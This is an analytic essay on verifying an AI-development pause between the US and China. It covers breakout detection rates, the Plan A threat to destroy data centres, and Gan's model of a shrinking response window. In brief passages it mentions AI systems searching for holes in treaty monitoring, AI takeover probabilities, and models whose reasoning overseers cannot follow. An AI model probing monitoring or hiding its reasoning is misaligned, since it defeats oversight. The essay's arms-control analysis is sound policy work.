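Taking several days to detect a violation could be too slow, because the computing capacity built up during the pause would allow very fast progress once someone broke the agreement. The violator could also copy its model weights and methods elsewhere before losing its data centres, which would give it a head start in the race that followed. Forethought worries that millions of expert-level AI systems could look for holes in the monitoring, and suggests building all AI systems to refuse such work.

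To speed up detection, Kokotajlo's Plan A would have research data centres publish their activity logs continuously, so that rival companies and governments could read them immediately. With monthly audits, a violation could go undetected for a month. Continuous publication would greatly shorten D if the violator left the monitoring intact. It would not address Forethought's concern about a violator that has tampered with the monitoring, because the published logs would then be false.

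**Slow destruction.** A violator could secretly disable the shutdown mechanism, disrupt the other side's forces and fly in troops to defend its data centres. Forethought suggests banning each country's military from the area around its own sites. Plan A partly addresses the problem by using two methods, so a violator would have to get around both the codes and the data centres' location. Destruction is more complicated with a third power such as Europe. If some of its data centres were within reach of China and others within reach of the United States, neither country could destroy them all alone, and each would have to trust its rival to destroy the rest.

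Forethought considers unwillingness to carry out the threat the most serious problem. The fear of retaliation that stops a country from launching a nuclear attack would here stop it from enforcing the agreement, because destroying the violator's data centres would mean losing its own. To prevent quick rebuilding, the enforcing country would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then could make up most of the economy.

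China would have a further reason to hesitate before punishing an American violation, because mutual destruction would reduce its computing capacity from more than half of America's to a tenth. In Forethought's figures for 2040, the United States has 35 percent of the world's capacity and China has 20 percent. After mutual destruction, each would be left with a reserve in proportion to what it had before the agreement, when the American share was 80 percent and the Chinese share was 8 percent.

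Kokotajlo agrees that the losses would be huge and says they should be, because otherwise governments would threaten destruction over tariffs. He thinks a country would accept such losses to prevent something it feared more, such as a rival about to disempower it, and would handle lesser dangers by diplomacy. When the interviewer pressed him, he conceded that countries might be "too chicken" to act if a new American government announced that it could now build superintelligence safely and the claim seemed probably true. He thinks even this would be better than the present course, because the world would have had several more years to prepare.

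His concession means the threat is credible against a violation that looks plainly catastrophic but weak against one that experts disagree about, which is the more likely kind. Forethought's remedy is to let reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval if they detect a violation. That would remove the hesitation but make false alarms far more dangerous. Even a one in 1,000 chance of a false alarm each day would add up to a 31 percent chance of a mistaken attack within a year.

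### A worked assessment

Suppose a government wants to know how likely it is to find a secret run of 10^26 FLOP in time to stop it. The inputs are illustrative. The violator has 10,000, 100,000 or 1 million hidden H100-equivalents running at the speed assumed earlier. The response is a strike on the site, and L is one month. The detection rate, m, is 0.1 findings a month. The constant-rate formula given earlier then gives the chance of a finding within the response window.

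The government could begin the count when the run starts or 12 months earlier, when the violator diverts the chips. The last column repeats the longer count but assumes that larger projects are easier to find, with detection rates of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Run time (months) | Chance, counted from the run | Window from diversion (months) | Chance, counted from diversion | Chance if larger projects are easier to find |
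|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.5 | 57% | 20.5 | 87% | 64% |
| 100,000 | 0.95 | 0 | 12.0 | 70% | 70% |
| 1 million | 0.1 | 0 | 11.1 | 67% | 89% |

The zeros mean that these runs would finish before a one-month response could take effect, even if someone discovered them on the first day. Shortening L to three weeks would barely help, since the window for 100,000 chips would be eight days and the chance of a finding within it about 3 percent.

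The two counts differ for the same project because the shorter one leaves out anything searchers could find before the run. The shorter count is correct if monitoring covers only what chips are computing, and the longer one is correct if intelligence agencies are also looking for missing chips, new buildings and unusual purchases. Most of the protection against large clusters therefore comes from monitoring the preparations.

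In the last column, the smallest project becomes the most dangerous. Its run takes ten times as long as the next size up, but the extra time does not offset how much harder the project is to find. If the government had used a single detection rate for all sizes, it would have concluded that the largest project was the main threat. The ranking is uncertain because nobody has measured how the detection rate changes with size, and it also depends on the other inputs. The next table starts from the last column above and changes one input at a time.

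| Change | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 1 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 70% | 89% |
| L of three months | 60% | 63% | 84% |
| L of six months | 54% | 50% | 70% |
| All detection rates halved | 40% | 45% | 67% |
| Three months of preparation instead of 12 | 44% | 26% | 34% |
| Training compute falls threefold during preparation | 51% | 68% | 89% |

For the two larger projects, the most damaging change is shorter preparation, which could happen if the violator already had a suitable building with power and cooling. The middle-sized project then becomes the most dangerous, because it is harder to find than the largest and much faster than the smallest. A government that got this result should look for empty industrial buildings with large power connections, even before it has reason to think they contain chips.

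All these figures assume that the government acts on every finding. If it carried out the strike only half the time, the chances of stopping the run in the base case would fall to 32, 35 and 45 percent. For the smallest project, this would reduce the chance more than lengthening the response from one month to six.

To get a single overall figure, the analyst needs a probability for each of the three sizes. If a violator has a 60 percent chance of having 10,000 chips, a 30 percent chance of having 100,000 and a 10 percent chance of having 1 million, the overall chance of finding the run in time is 68 percent. If there is a one in five chance that the other party cheats at all, the chance of a secret run that nobody finds in time is about 6 percent. The analyst should report both figures, as with hidden capacity.

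Whether 68 percent is enough depends on what the agreement is for. It may be enough for deterrence. By the earlier calculation, a penalty worth about half of the expected gain would deter a violator that believed the other side would act. But if one completed run could cause a disaster, a 32 percent chance of missing it is far too high, and the government needs lower compute limits, fewer hidden chips or a better search. The calculation cannot determine how much risk is acceptable. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban, and the United States asked for seven. As Daley notes, neither number came from seismology; each reflected how much uncertainty a government was prepared to accept.

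### How estimates go wrong

Ambiguous estimates of breakout time usually give a length of time but no dated event at either end. For the project with 10,000 chips, "breakout time" could mean 9.5 months from the start of the run or 21.5 months from the diversion of the chips. Readers can check an estimate for this fault by asking what the violator has already done on the first day and what it possesses on the last.

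**A median is the wrong measure when the worst case matters.** At a detection rate of 0.05 a month, half of all violations are detected within 13.9 months. The response window for the smallest project is 20.5 months, so an analyst could truthfully report that the typical violation would be detected more than six months before the deadline. Yet 36 percent of violations would still be undetected at the deadline. Words such as "typically" or "on average" beside a single positive margin are a sign of this mistake. Reporting the chance that the margin is negative avoids it.

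People may choose the inputs to an estimate to suit the policy they favor. In the nuclear test-ban debate, experts knew that a country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity, but how practical this was depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. According to Daley, opponents of a ban stressed the assumptions that made evasion easy and treated any remaining chance of evasion as a reason to reject the ban, while supporters stressed how hard evasion would be. He expects the same dispute over compute limits.

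The worked assessment can be skewed just as easily. For a project with 100,000 chips, a supporter of an agreement might choose 12 months of preparation, a detection rate of 0.2 and a response time of two weeks, which give a 92 percent chance of a finding in time. An opponent might choose three months of preparation, a detection rate of 0.05 and a response time of three months, which give a 5 percent chance. Each of these inputs is defensible on its own. One warning sign is that all the uncertain choices favour the same conclusion. Another is that the analyst varies the inputs that hardly affect the result and holds the decisive ones fixed.

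### Checking and reporting an estimate

The detection rate is the easiest uncertain input to test, because the construction dates of many data centres are known. An organiser could pick a sample of these data centres and give searchers, month by month, only the satellite images and records that existed at the time. The searchers would cover whole regions without knowing which contained a site and record when they would have reported one.

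Suppose the sample has 20 sites and the test covers 12 months. The searchers find 12 sites, after an average of five months, and miss the other eight. The estimated rate is the number of findings divided by the total months of searching before a finding or the end of the test:

m = 12 ÷ (12 × 5 + 8 × 12) = 0.077 a month

With so few sites, the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.04 to 0.13. The organiser should also count false reports, since searchers can always find more sites by flagging more buildings. The owners of ordinary data centres are not trying to hide them, so the result is probably too high for secret ones. A second test on disguised buildings, or on military sites that satellites once missed, would show how much too high it is.

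Governments can measure part of L in exercises. Officials would receive a realistic file of evidence without advance notice, and an observer would time each step until they issued an order. An exercise can reveal, for example, that two ministries each expect the other to confirm the finding, but it cannot show whether leaders would accept the risk of war. Past cases are a better guide to the political steps. NIPP's *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* examines German rearmament after the Treaty of Versailles, the Krasnoyarsk radar, Iraq and North Korea.

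Analysts should write down each input and its range before they calculate anything, so that it is harder to choose inputs that suit a policy. Daley recommends that verification tests use threat models agreed in advance, disclose their funding and give confidence intervals, and that independent teams repeat them. He wants the United States and China to begin such tests before their positions harden. His proposal follows the example of the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades testing methods that governments later used to verify the nuclear test ban, although he thinks AI would require much shorter cycles.

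A usable report then has to state the starting step, the final capability, the planned response, the range of hidden capacity and the chance of a finding in time. For the worked assessment, it could read as follows:

If the other party diverted 10,000 to 1 million H100-equivalents today and needed 12 months to prepare a run of 10^26 FLOP, the chance of a finding at least one month before the run ended would be 64 to 89 percent. If it already had a building with power and needed only three months, the chance would be 26 to 44 percent. These figures rely on assumed detection rates that nobody has tested, and they assume that the government strikes the site within a month of every finding. They do not include the probability that the other party cheats.

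The report should also carry an expiry date, because algorithmic progress will make its figures too optimistic.

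## How the response window shrinks during a pause

Better algorithms and growing compute both make a breakout estimate go out of date. Growing compute matters most under an agreement that stops AI development while both sides keep installing chips. During such a pause, the gap between the two countries' best models can stay the same while the time available to respond to a violation falls by half. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates how fast this response time shrinks and how long two rivals could keep the agreement going.

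### How long a follower takes to catch up

In Gan's main example, a leading country and a follower six months behind it agree to pause. If the follower secretly carries on, its own research moves it forward at a speed a. The follower also gains from what the leader has already done, for example by copying methods or training on the outputs of the leader's models. Gan calls this diffusion and assumes that it closes a fixed share, δ, of the remaining gap, G, each month. The gap therefore shrinks at a speed of a + δG.

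Diffusion slows as the follower gets closer, because less remains to copy. The time until the gap reaches zero is:

catch-up time = ln(1 + δG/a) ÷ δ

A six-month lead means that the follower would close the gap in six months at its starting speed, so G ÷ (a + δG) = 6. Catching up takes 12 months if diffusion closes 13.3 percent of the remaining gap each month (δ) and starts out 3.9 times as fast as the follower's own research (a). For a gap (G) of 100 units, the follower starts at 16.7 units a month, with 13.3 from diffusion and 3.4 from its own research. After six months it has closed 69 units but slowed to 7.5 units a month, because diffusion slows as the gap narrows, and the other 31 units take six more months.

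The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan infers the importance of diffusion from these judgements, not from data. If the catch-up time is 12 months, a four-month lead implies that diffusion supplies 94 percent of the follower's starting speed, and an eight-month lead implies 58 percent.

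### Why the time falls while the gap stays fixed

While both countries comply, neither model improves and G does not change. But Gan assumes that each country's installed compute doubles every six months, and that quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research. A follower that starts cheating a year into the pause can therefore do its own research twice as fast as one that started on the first day.

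Doubling a in the formula cuts the catch-up time from 12 months to 8.2, and doubling it again cuts the time to 5.1. Gan's full model gives 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 after two. The full model uses a lower δ (10.6 percent) and lets research speed up during the catch-up as compute grows and the follower's models improve.

Suppose the monitors can reliably find a violation within ten months, and the leader can restart at once. That is fast enough if the follower starts cheating on the first day of the pause. If it starts in month 12, however, it catches up after 8.6 months, and a violation found at ten months is found more than a month too late. Anyone who judged the danger by comparing the two countries' best models would have seen no change during that first year.

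A follower with more compute would need less time to catch up, even at the start of the pause. If it had as much compute as the leader, but was still six months behind and relied only on its own research, it would catch up in 4.4 months. It would need less than six months because it would be repeating work the leader did with fewer chips. A year into the pause it would need only 2.4 months, and after two years 1.2 months.

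At the other extreme, Gan's main example assumes that the follower's own research is as fast as 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would allow, and that the rest of its progress comes from diffusion. China already has far more compute than that, and Plan A would give it more. By Forethought's figures for 2040, China would have 57 percent as much as the United States. In Gan's model, a follower with half the leader's compute and no diffusion catches up in six months, so 12 months looks too long for the later years of such an agreement.

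If two countries are equally capable, whichever one cheats is ahead at once, so Gan counts the time the cheater needs to build a decisive lead. If that takes 12 months of full-speed progress at the start of the pause, it takes 7.0 months one year in and 3.9 months two years in.

### How much monitoring would deter cheating

Gan then asks how good the monitoring has to be. His main example sets the response time at zero, so the response window, w, equals the catch-up time. At a constant detection rate m, the chance of detection within the window is 1 − e^(−mw).

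Whether that chance deters a country depends on what the country values. Gan assigns each country 1 unit for surviving and 4 for sole strategic control. If both pause or both race, they split the 4 units equally. He puts the risk of catastrophe at 10 percent if neither country advances, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. He subtracts 0.8 units for developing AI and 0.2 for pausing.

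| Outcome for a country | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| It cheats and the rival does not respond in time | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It keeps waiting while the rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

If a finding comes in time, the injured country restarts its own programme, because racing is worth 1.0 to it and waiting only 0.6. The threat to restart is therefore credible. A cheater gets 1.0 if the other side finds out in time and 3.2 if it does not, while a country that complies gets 2.5. Complying is the better choice if:

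e^(−mw) × (3.2 − 1.0) ≤ 2.5 − 1.0

Taking logarithms gives mw ≥ ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383. Gan calls this number ξ, the temptation to cheat. Dividing by w gives the condition for deterrence, m ≥ ξ/w. With a window of 12 months, the monitors need a rate of 0.032 findings a month, and halving the window doubles the rate they need.

Iklé doubted that restorative measures would deter violations, but in Gan's example restarting does deter them, because both countries regard a race as much worse than the pause. A violator gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it fails.

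### What the parties would pay for monitoring

Better monitoring costs more, and neither country will join a pause if its share of the cost exceeds its gain. Each gains 1.5 from a joint pause compared with a race. Gan sets each country's cost at 27 times m, the rate of findings, so the highest rate either will accept is 1.5/27, or 0.056 findings a month. This is an average of one finding every 18 months of violation.

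The agreement is workable only if the parties will pay for at least the rate needed for deterrence. That requires a window of at least 0.383/0.056, or 6.9 months, which Gan calls the critical window. The next table shows how the example approaches this limit.

| Month in which cheating starts | Response window (months) | Findings per month needed to deter | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring |
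|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The window falls to 6.9 months in month 18.9. After that, the countries could still deter cheating, but each would rather race than pay for the monitoring. In month 24, the pause is worth 0.70 after monitoring costs, compared with 1.0 for racing.

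The date moves a good deal when the inputs change. Gan's main example is a planned pause of 36 months.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement is workable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never workable |
| The response takes one month | 14.8 |
| The response takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
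| The leader would win 55 percent of control in a race | 10.8 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |

If monitoring costs half as much, the critical window falls to 3.4 months. The planned end of the pause then sets the limit at month 31.8, because a follower that started cheating later would not catch up before the leader restarted on schedule. If monitoring costs twice as much, the critical window is 13.8 months, which is longer than the window on the first day.

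When the leader expects to win more in a race, the follower's share of control falls to 45 percent, so the follower gains less from cooperating and has more reason to cheat.

Shared safety research makes the pause more valuable. In the main example, the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader. If the agreement commits it to match the leader, and inspectors check that it does, the chance of catastrophe in Gan's simulation falls by about a third for a 36-month pause. He applies the same cut to the risk in the game, lowering it from 10 percent to 6.8 percent. This raises the value of the pause from 2.5 to 2.6, so cheating is less tempting and the parties will pay for more monitoring. The critical window falls to 5.4 months. Checking safety research would add to the cost of monitoring, but the agreement would still last longer than before if that cost rose by less than 27 percent.

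### Deterrence with a one-in-three chance of detection

Gan's condition requires only weak monitoring. At the minimum rate, the chance of a finding within the window is 32 percent, and the average wait for a finding is 31 months at the start of the pause. A violator would succeed 68 percent of the time and is deterred only because it prefers the certainty of the pause to that gamble.

Deterrence therefore protects the other party only if the violator weighs the outcomes as Gan assumes. A government that valued control more, or underestimated the monitors' competence, might cheat and would probably get away with it.

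m has to be at least ln(10)/w to hold a violator's chance of success to 10 percent. With a 12-month window, that is 0.19 findings a month, six times the rate needed for deterrence and about three and a half times the most the parties would pay for. They would buy that much monitoring only if it cost less than 30 percent of what Gan assumes. If they bought as much as they were willing to at the assumed cost, a violator that started on the first day would still have a 51 percent chance of success.

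As a rough comparison, Epoch AI's public search for data centres has a detection rate of about 0.035 a month, which would be just enough to deter cheating at the start of the pause but too low within about four months. The worked assessment of hidden training runs used 0.1 a month for a middle-sized project, nearly twice the rate that Gan's two governments would pay for.

### Testing the assumptions

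Gan says that the values he gives to survival and control are not based on evidence, and his risks and monitoring cost are also illustrative. The risks matter a great deal, because a government that doubts AI is dangerous is both more tempted to cheat and less willing to pay for inspections. If a government thinks catastrophe is 10 percent likely whether neither, one or both countries advance, it values a race at 1.9, undetected cheating at 3.7 and the pause still at 2.5. Its temptation to cheat rises from 0.383 to 1.1, and it will pay for only 0.022 findings a month. It would need a window of 49 months, so the agreement could not begin.

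If a race is too dangerous, the leader's threat to restart is not credible. When Gan uses the risks of disaster from his own simulation, 2.3 percent for a 36-month pause and 80 percent for a race, the leader would rather let the follower win than race until six months of safety research have made a race more survivable. In this case, the agreement is workable only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. With a milder simulated risk of 28 percent for a race, it is workable for about three days, because the countries gain too little from the pause to justify monitoring.

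The simulated risks also come from the AI Futures Project. *How to pace the US frontier* gives a 75 percent chance of an AI takeover at full speed and a 40 percent chance under strict regulation, both "for the sake of example". The length of the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from automating software engineering to surpassing the best human experts at everything, matters much less. Doubling it from 18 to 36 months moves the last workable month only from 18.9 to 19.1.

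More fundamentally, the follower may gain little by catching up. In Gan's model, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader after 12 months. But even if the leader notices nothing and restarts only when the 36-month pause ends, the leader reaches the top of the scale first, in month 39.6. This is because the follower has nobody to copy once it is ahead, and its own research runs at about an eighth of the leader's speed. If the decisive event is reaching the top level, the follower's cheating never succeeds and the shrinking window does not matter. Gan's limit applies when a temporary lead is itself valuable, for instance because a country could use its better model for a cyberattack before the other side restarted.

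The leader could cheat too. Gan's main example gives the follower a fixed 12 months to discover this, even though the leader's compute is also growing. If that window also shrinks, and a leader needs 12 months of full-speed progress to gain a decisive lead, the last workable month falls from 18.9 to 12.4. A follower might reasonably worry more about this than the leader worries about being overtaken, since it is the leader's cheating that could settle the race.

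Gan also assumes that a cheating follower can use its growing national stock of chips. That describes an overt breakout, or a secret run on declared chips that inspectors fail to recognise. A project confined to hidden chips has far less compute, and its stock does not grow if inspectors control new production. Under the simple formula, a project with a tenth of the follower's compute would take about 20 months to catch up, and growth in the declared data centres alone would not shorten this. Better algorithms, which Gan's model leaves out, would shorten it, and the hidden project could get them because Plan A requires companies to publish their methods.

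Gan assumes that compute grows fourfold a year, which may not fit the agreement he has in mind. According to Forethought, compute under Plan A would grow about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033 but only 1.3-fold to twofold a year from 2034 to 2040, and the plan's long pause would run from 2035 to 2040. By the simple formula, the window falls to 6.9 months after about 17 months at Gan's rate, after a little under three years at twofold growth, and after more than eight years at 1.3-fold growth, by which time the five-year pause would have ended.

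### The dispute over letting compute grow

Forethought raises a related objection to Plan A that it calls the problem of dry tinder. Plan A holds back AI software while the world builds many more chips, so a race that began after the agreement failed would be much faster than one that began today. Forethought uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times as much compute makes AI progress about five times as fast. Compute grows about 100-fold by 2033, which makes progress 25 times as fast, and another 100-fold by 2040, which makes it about 600 times as fast. Progress that would have taken a year would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

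The multiplier is uncertain. In a follow-up post to *Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's best guess is that a tenfold cut in compute slows progress sixfold, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8. If each tenfold increase speeds up progress by the same factor, this interval implies that a 100-fold increase would speed it up 12 to 64 times, so a year of progress would take between six days and a month.

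Gan's assumption is more cautious. In his model, ten times the compute makes research 3.2 times as fast, and 100 times makes it ten times as fast. If he had used Forethought's fivefold figure, the window in the simple formula would take about 12 months instead of 17 to shrink to 6.9 months.

Very large multipliers are hard to believe because some work cannot be hurried. A commenter on the forum version of Forethought's post pointed out that more chips will not speed up an experiment that takes a week to give a result. A developer would have to find a way around almost every such delay to fit a year of progress into a day. A 25-fold speedup is easier to believe because it allows two weeks for that year of progress, but it still assumes that few steps take longer than that. At either speed, the year of progress would be complete before the governments in the earlier response table could act,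 since restarting a programme took 95 days and a prepared strike took 30.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* concedes that international agreements can leave large amounts of compute unused for development, which could cause a very fast takeoff once an agreement ends. The project's answer is Plan A's threat to destroy data centres. The project still wants compute to grow, partly because methods leak to secret projects more easily than chips do. More compute also lets developers use safer but less efficient methods, such as large models that reason in words people can read. A smaller model might match their performance by reasoning in a form that nobody can follow.

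Forethought agrees that such large models are probably safer, but leans towards the opposite order, in which governments first ban new chips and chip factories and let AI improve slowly through software. If they later found they could not trust the resulting models, they could allow more compute. Governments that let compute grow first and then changed course would have to destroy very expensive data centres and factories, which the owners would resist. Forethought admits that software would leak to secret projects, and suggests that legitimate developers could favour methods that work only at large scale or run badly on other hardware. Forethought is not sure which order is safer.

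One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of the scenario proposed that governments go further and dismantle the supply chain for advanced chips, which might take 10 to 20 years to rebuild. The commenter argued that regulators would be much better at handling physical objects, such as chips and chip factories, than at handling algorithms. A member of the project replied that 100,000 hidden chips confer little advantage in Plan A's world but might be decisive in a world where nobody else has many. The commenter expected most of those chips to fail within about five years, and thought a secret project would be more dangerous in Plan A's world, where it could take over some of the existing chips and robots.

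Supporters of capping compute and supporters of letting it grow mostly worry about different violations. A cap gives other countries more time to respond if a country turns its declared chips to forbidden use, because that country has fewer chips. But a cap also makes hidden chips matter more, because they become a larger share of the world's total. Letting compute grow looks better to someone who thinks the agreement will hold but some chips will escape inspection. Someone who expects the agreement to collapse should prefer a cap, since every chip installed before the collapse would speed up the race that followed.

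### Keeping the window open

Parties that want a long pause can slow the growth of compute without stopping it. If compute doubled every year instead of every six months, the window in the simple formula would take about 33 months to fall to 6.9 months. Stopping compute growth completely would keep the window at 12 months for as long as algorithms did not improve. Parties can also limit diffusion from the leader to the follower. Gan calculates that halving diffusion would lengthen the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while slowing the follower's own research by a quarter would lengthen it to 13.5. Better security at the leader's companies would therefore help even if the follower kept all its chips.

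If compute keeps growing, the agreement can set a stricter standard for each successive period. In Gan's main example, detection and response together must take less than 12 months for a violation that starts on the first day, 8.6 months for one that starts after a year, and 5.7 months for one that starts after two years. The inspectors would have to roughly double their detection rate over those two years to keep the same deterrent. If they stayed at the original rate, their chance of finding a violation in time would fall from 32 percent to 24 percent after one year and 17 percent after two. The parties should agree on the timetable and the budget at the start, because by month 24 they would no longer be willing to pay.

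A fixed end date reduces the need for detection. If a pause lasts just under 12 months, the leader restarts before the follower can catch up, even if nobody finds the violation. A longer pause can work for the same reason. If the restart is fixed for month 25, a follower that starts cheating in month 19 has only six months to catch up and needs almost seven. Before month 18.9, the parties can still do enough monitoring to deter cheating. On Gan's inputs, a pause of about 25 months is therefore workable to the end if being overtaken is the main concern.

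Such a limit might preserve most of the benefit. In Gan's simulation, the chance of catastrophe is 80 percent in a race, 27 percent after a joint pause of 12 months, 7 percent after 24 months and 2.3 percent after 36. These figures assume that the first country to reach the top of the scale can make the other's programme harmless. Without that assumption, the chance of catastrophe after a 24-month pause is 79 percent, and ending the pause on schedule looks far less attractive.

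Governments could instead agree to short pauses and decide at regular reviews whether to extend them. But an extension removes the protection of the end date. A follower that began cheating in month 6 of a 12-month pause would catch up with the leader in month 16, so it would fail if the leader restarted on time but succeed if the leader agreed to another year. Each review therefore has to establish that nobody has already started cheating and recalculate the window from the number of chips then installed. Inspectors would have to finish checking for cheating before the parties voted, and the leader would have to be ready to restart if they could not.
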